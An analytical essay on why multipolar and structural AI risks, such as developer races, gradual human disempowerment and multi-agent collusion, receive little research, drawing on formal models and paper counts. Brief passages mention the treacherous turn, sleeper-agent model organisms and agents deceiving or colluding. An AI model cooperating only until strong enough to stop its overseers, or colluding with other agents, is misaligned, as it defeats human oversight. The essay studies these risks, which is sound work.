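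In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden instead described a model as an imaginary world, a little like a realistic novel. Readers judge whether that world could be real, given what they know about how the real world works, and then infer that similar causes may have similar effects outside the model. By this standard, the race between two developers is fairly credible, because companies do compete for large prizes and moving faster can mean running fewer tests. It is less credible when both developers know the risk and agree on it, since leading AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is.

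Like any valid deduction, a formal model in a sense only returns what its authors put in, as critics often say, but it can still be informative when the conclusion isn't obvious. Few people would have guessed from the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own abilities. Sahoo's result that capacity will never grow is less informative, because it is clear from a close reading of the equation.

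Another objection is that the models leave out how people respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse, and omit strikes, protests and political conflict. It cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Researchers could add resistance to Sahoo's equation as a term that grows when capacity falls. They would then have to specify who resists, how much power those people have, and whether AI weakens that power, all of which a prose scenario can leave vague.

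Race models also take institutions as fixed. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race. This follows in the model because the accord sets no limit on speed. But the model leaves out Congress, which might set a limit if the accord's audits turned up something alarming enough.

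### Agreement and disagreement between the models

In most of the race models, developers take more risk than they would choose together when the winner takes most of the prize and everyone shares the damage. Developers can be cautious instead if coming second is nearly as good as winning, or if the danger is high and firms can respond to each other. In Gan's model, companies also slow to the pace they would choose together if they all publish every discovery immediately, because nobody can then get ahead.

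More competing teams usually increase the danger, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. Only weak teams then take risks, and when there are many teams, the winner is unlikely to be weak.

The models differ on whether transparency reduces risk. It raises the risk in *Racing to the Precipice*, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find both effects in a model where firms can stop permanently. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race forever. But when firms only partly trust each other, faster news can at first make matters worse, because each waits for the other to stop first. Much of the difference comes from what firms learn, since knowing a rival's strength can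 encourage risk while seeing that it has stopped can encourage restraint. A regulator who wants more transparency therefore has to decide what to disclose.

The models also differ on the effects of unilateral restraint. In Gan's model, one company's slowdown achieves little because its rivals slow down only partially. In *Racing to Ruin*, if the danger is high enough and everyone can see a firm stop, its rival stops too.

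The models agree much less about gradual disempowerment. If machines can do every job and keep multiplying, labour's share of income falls, but wages might stay level or fall, and people's total income depends on who owns the machines. Whether a loss of capacity is permanent depends on how fast institutions can rebuild it. The hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues also requires that lost wages lead to lost political influence, and none of the published models described here derives that link. Sahoo assumes that institutions already delegate to AI, Oberman studies a single user, and Korinek and Suh model wages without including a government that could stop responding to citizens.

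## Does the lack of methods explain the neglect?

We can roughly estimate how much work exists on multipolar and structural risks, but it is harder to tell whether better methods would have led to more, because lack of interest or commercial priorities could also explain the gap.

### How much work there is

For a project, a student looked for papers on multi-agent evaluations, tests in which several agents based on language models interact or share an environment. The student took the first 500 results of a Google Scholar search, had a language model pick out 85 and checked those by hand. With a few additions from reference lists and colleagues, this left 32 papers. The student sorted them by Hammond and colleagues' three kinds of failure, putting some papers under more than one kind. Miscoordination appeared in 26 papers, conflict in about half and collusion in only five.

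All five collusion papers used party games such as Werewolf, in which players are supposed to deceive one another. A model that plays well has some of the skills it would need to collude, but it might not collude in a market. Few of the 32 papers covered the dangers that AI companies usually test for. Three measured persuasion, one measured autonomy, and one measured the ability to do AI research.

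The search missed some relevant work. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer published their experiment with price-setting agents in 2024, and it isn't among the five. They are economists, and a search for "multi-agent" together with "evaluation" or "benchmark" may not have found their paper. The survey also seems to date from 2025, before many of the experiments with populations of agents.

A larger tally covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model read the titles and abstracts, classified 2,328 papers as AI safety and assigned each of those one subject. The table shows some of the subjects.

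| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |

Multi-agent safety is a small subject, but by this count it is nine times as large as research on model organisms, one of the standard methods. Some studies of model organisms were probably counted under other subjects, and AI companies publish much of their safety research outside conferences. Economists and political scientists also publish mostly outside conferences.

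*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the research group Arb, lists about 800 links to papers and posts. Its six "multi-agent first" research agendas have 62 outputs, or about 8%, compared with 202 for interpretability and 183 for evaluations. This broad category includes work on whose values an AI should follow. The two agendas on aligning several AI systems have 24 outputs, or 3%. These numbers are approximate, since one reader found three made-up titles in another part of the list.

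Arb leaves out policy, strategy and indirect risks, and admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write a paper about. Both counts would probably miss a good essay on why states might stop serving their citizens. The counts are therefore decent evidence that technical work on multipolar risk is scarce, but very weak evidence about how much work exists on structural risk.

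A small share of research also isn't neglect if the subject deserves no more. But the field's stated priorities are broader than its output. For instance, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a separate section on assessing and predicting AI's downstream impacts.

### Why methods might matter

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth imagines two newcomers who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on finding out what a model really knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and switches to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Over time, the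 field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters more. Wentworth adds that many people flinch from a hard problem as soon as they see it and come up with reasons afterwards.

Suppose 100 researchers start out evenly divided between a subject with good experiments and one without. Each year, 10% of the people in the first subject leave, compared with 50% in the second. After three years, about 36 remain in the first and 6 in the second, so the second has about 15% of the remaining researchers, even though nobody thought it less important. But its share would also be 15% if only 15 of the 100 had chosen it at the start and people had left both subjects at the same rate. Counting papers can't show which of these happened, but records of who starts and who leaves each subject could, and funders probably have some of those records.

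In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. His suggestions included historical case studies, indicators of disempowerment and replies to critics. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. He promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received, and had received seven when he last updated the offer. Many of the projects need no testbed, so the modest response is limited evidence that few people were interested, though others may have started work without writing to him.

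Like Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation says that empirical work on agents with different owners is "bottlenecked" by the need for realistic testbeds. Besides testbeds, it wants to fund ways of using data from real deployments to design test environments and check their external validity. This claim covers only empirical work, so it doesn't explain why few people write about the history, law or theory of these risks.

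Duvenaud comes closer to blaming the neglect on the state of the discipline as a whole. He thinks there is still too little funding for work on the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates only until it is strong enough to stop. But he describes gradual disempowerment as "much less shovel-ready as a discipline", which presumably means it has fewer well-defined projects for funders to support.

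Wentworth's argument is about the core problems of alignment, not multipolar risks, and he assumes that most researchers are looking in the wrong place. He wants to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he says can see how to start on the hard problems. On this view, the field lacks skilled people more than it lacks methods. In his example, Alice moves to governance, which is closer to structural risk and has fewer experiments. Many real people have apparently made a similar choice. By one estimate, the number of full-time workers in non-technical AI safety grew from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, while the number in technical work doubled to 600. The estimate doesn't show how many of the 500 study structural risks, but a shortage of experiments hasn't kept people out of non-technical work.

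### Rarity and more pressing problems

Hammond and colleagues instead attribute the neglect to the rarity of multi-agent systems and the unsolved problems of single agents. When they wrote, the multi-agent systems in use often operated in tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses.

If the obstacle was that multi-agent systems were rare, research should increase as companies deploy more agents, even if methods stay the same. Research does seem to have increased. Arb added its multi-agent group in the 2025 edition, and the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners issued their call for proposals in 2026. But language-model agents made multi-agent systems more common and experiments on them cheaper at about the same time, so the increase fits either explanation.

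Competition between AI companies is a better test because it was already common before anyone deployed groups of advanced agents, so rarity can't explain why safety researchers paid it little attention. The researchers who did study it early often used formal models, such as the one Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013. These models need no data or testbed, so this history fits somewhat better with the explanation that a lack of methods caused the neglect.

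Hammond and colleagues also attribute the neglect to priorities. Someone who thinks one misaligned system could be catastrophic may reasonably work on that risk first, and would probably do so even with an excellent testbed for markets.

### Doubts about the risks themselves

Some people have thought about these risks and decided to work on something else. When Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, announced its launch in March 2025, someone asked whether it would develop plans to avoid gradual disempowerment. A team member replied that such work was in scope and that some colleagues were quite worried, but was personally doubtful. The team member thought people would probably foresee and prevent the bad scenarios, especially with help from advanced AI, and that the more likely scenarios might be alien rather than bad. The reply also said that where the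 outcome would be bad, changing the course of history seemed particularly hard.

The questioner answered that foreseeing a social dilemma, such as the one in the fishery example, doesn't prevent it. The questioner also objected to the assumption that other people would deal with the problem if it was real, and said that the risk was currently neglected and might be important enough to justify a lot of work just to make it tractable.

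If these doubts explain the neglect, a sceptic would still stay away after someone built a trustworthy simulation. That is plausible for sceptics who think the future might be alien but not bad, because that is a judgement about values. But whether people would prevent the bad scenarios is partly an empirical question. Duvenaud says the crux for him is whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or compete to make binding commitments first. A state with a weaker diplomat might also refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing out later.

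Researchers could run that negotiation with a series of increasingly capable models and see whether agreements became more common. The results might not hold for real states, but they could shift a sceptic's view in either direction.

The doubt that people can steer history may also result partly from the lack of methods. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours thinks more people should study gradual disempowerment but says it is unclear which interventions are best. If nobody can test which interventions work better, people may conclude that none would work.

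Other critics say the threat is not clearly specified. A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* looks for a version of the threat that doesn't depend crucially on misaligned AI, that disempowers all humans instead of concentrating power among a few, and that is about as plausible as a coup using AI. It finds no version that meets all three conditions, though it considers one with moderately misaligned AI worth some thought.

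Vagueness does not explain all of the neglect. If it did, researchers would work most on the risks with the clearest definitions, but the student found no evaluation of price collusion, which economists have defined and measured for decades. Vagueness probably does hold back research on gradual disempowerment, because nobody can build a good test of influence before deciding what influence is. Researchers lack a method there because they lack a definition, and a bigger simulation would not help.

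### Companies' priorities and other disciplines

AI companies have an obvious reason to study their own models, since they can retrain those models but can't reform political institutions such as parliaments. Shah and colleagues gave a similar reason for leaving structural risks out of their safety plan. If company priorities explain the neglect, we should find much more attention to multi-agent risks in research done without company involvement.

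In the conference tally, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on 107, 74 and 51 safety papers, so these companies had a part in at most 232, or 10%. Even if none of those papers was about multi-agent safety, the subject would make up only 45 of the other 2,096, or 2.1%. Company researchers alone therefore can't account for the small share. This check is rough, because the tally misses some affiliations and companies also influence academics by hiring their students and releasing the models they study. A single large donor might also have a lot of influence. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next most frequently credited philanthropic funder appears in ten.

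Company priorities may better explain the neglect inside AI companies. Over two years, Duvenaud asked many people at the major companies, including founders, to describe in detail a good future after human-level AI. Almost nobody had thought about it much. The closest thing to a plan he found was a checklist that barely mentioned power, the state or the role of humans. People can think about such questions without a testbed, so a lack of methods doesn't explain this neglect well.

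Another possibility is that other disciplines are already doing the work. If so, a search outside AI safety should find a lot of relevant research, and it does, including economists' studies of young workers' jobs and of price-setting agents. The neglect is therefore smaller than it appears from a count of AI safety papers.

But economists also tend to study the parts they have data on. They can track monthly employment in payroll records but have no comparable record of political influence. Douglas complains that many existing models take property rights and similar foundations of society for granted. So method may explain which parts of the subject other disciplines leave out.

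### Whether worry or method comes first

Researchers worried about deceptive AI long before they could experiment on it. Nick Bostrom described the treacherous turn in a 2014 book, but the best-known deceptive model organisms, called sleeper agents, date from 2024. People built the method because they were already worried, so a subject that lacks a method need not stay neglected.

But it took ten years, and experiments became common only once language models were capable enough to be trained as deceptive examples. In the conference tally, scheming and deception went from almost no papers to a recognisable subject within a few years. Attention seems to have come first, and a workable method then let many more people contribute.

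Research on gradual disempowerment is at an earlier stage, since Kulveit and colleagues published their paper only in 2025. Some of the shortage may exist because researchers have had little time to follow up, and more papers could appear over the next few years without any breakthrough in method.

Researchers also sometimes run simulations before they can check the results. Most of the simulations that the PIMMUR auditors could assess, for example, were not compared with data about real people. Researchers have already simulated culture too. *system level safety evaluations* cites a simulation in which thousands of interacting agents became polarised much as people do. Simulations are plentiful and easy to run, but validated ones are scarce.

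The first premise was that research effort goes to questions on which researchers can produce and check results. The evidence that effort depends on being able to produce results is much stronger than the evidence that it depends on being able to check them. Researchers who can run and publish a simulation may do so even if no one could tell whether it was wrong.

### Topics with and without testbeds

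Comparing topics within multipolar and structural risk is more informative than comparing the whole area with the rest of AI safety, because the topics share many of the same people and funders. If the available methods determine how much research gets done, we would expect more research on the topics with good testbeds.

| Topic | How researchers can check a result | Existing work |
|---|---|---|
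| Teams of agents | See whether the team finished its task | 26 of the 32 evaluations |
| Collusion | Compare prices with the competitive level | 5 of the 32, all party games, plus some pricing experiments |
| Culture | Compare simulated opinions with surveys, though few studies do | Many simulations |
| States | No experimental check yet for a state that no longer needs its citizens | Mostly essays, historical comparisons and formal models |

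The difference in how much experimental research markets and states receive fits the view that a lack of methods explains the neglect. Researchers can reproduce a market much more closely than a government, and few of them run experiments on how governments lose interest in their citizens.

The lack of methods explains the amount of research on collusion and culture less well. Collusion has a testbed and a clear measure, but there are far fewer evaluations of it than of teamwork. A likely reason is that companies want to sell teams of agents that work well together, so they benefit directly from research on miscoordination. Simulations of culture are common even though researchers seldom validate them.

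The lack of methods probably explains the shortage of experiments on states better than it explains the shortage of research on the subject as a whole. The wider shortage seems to be due at least as much to priorities, the subject's newness and doubts about the threat.

The grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners offered in 2026 could provide a better test. If the new testbeds attract researchers who had worked only on single models, and they stay after the grants end, a lack of methods was probably holding them back. But the money might have attracted them instead. To find out which, funders could give some teams a testbed and others the same amount of money for work that doesn't need one, such as history or theory, and see which teams are still working on the subject three years later.
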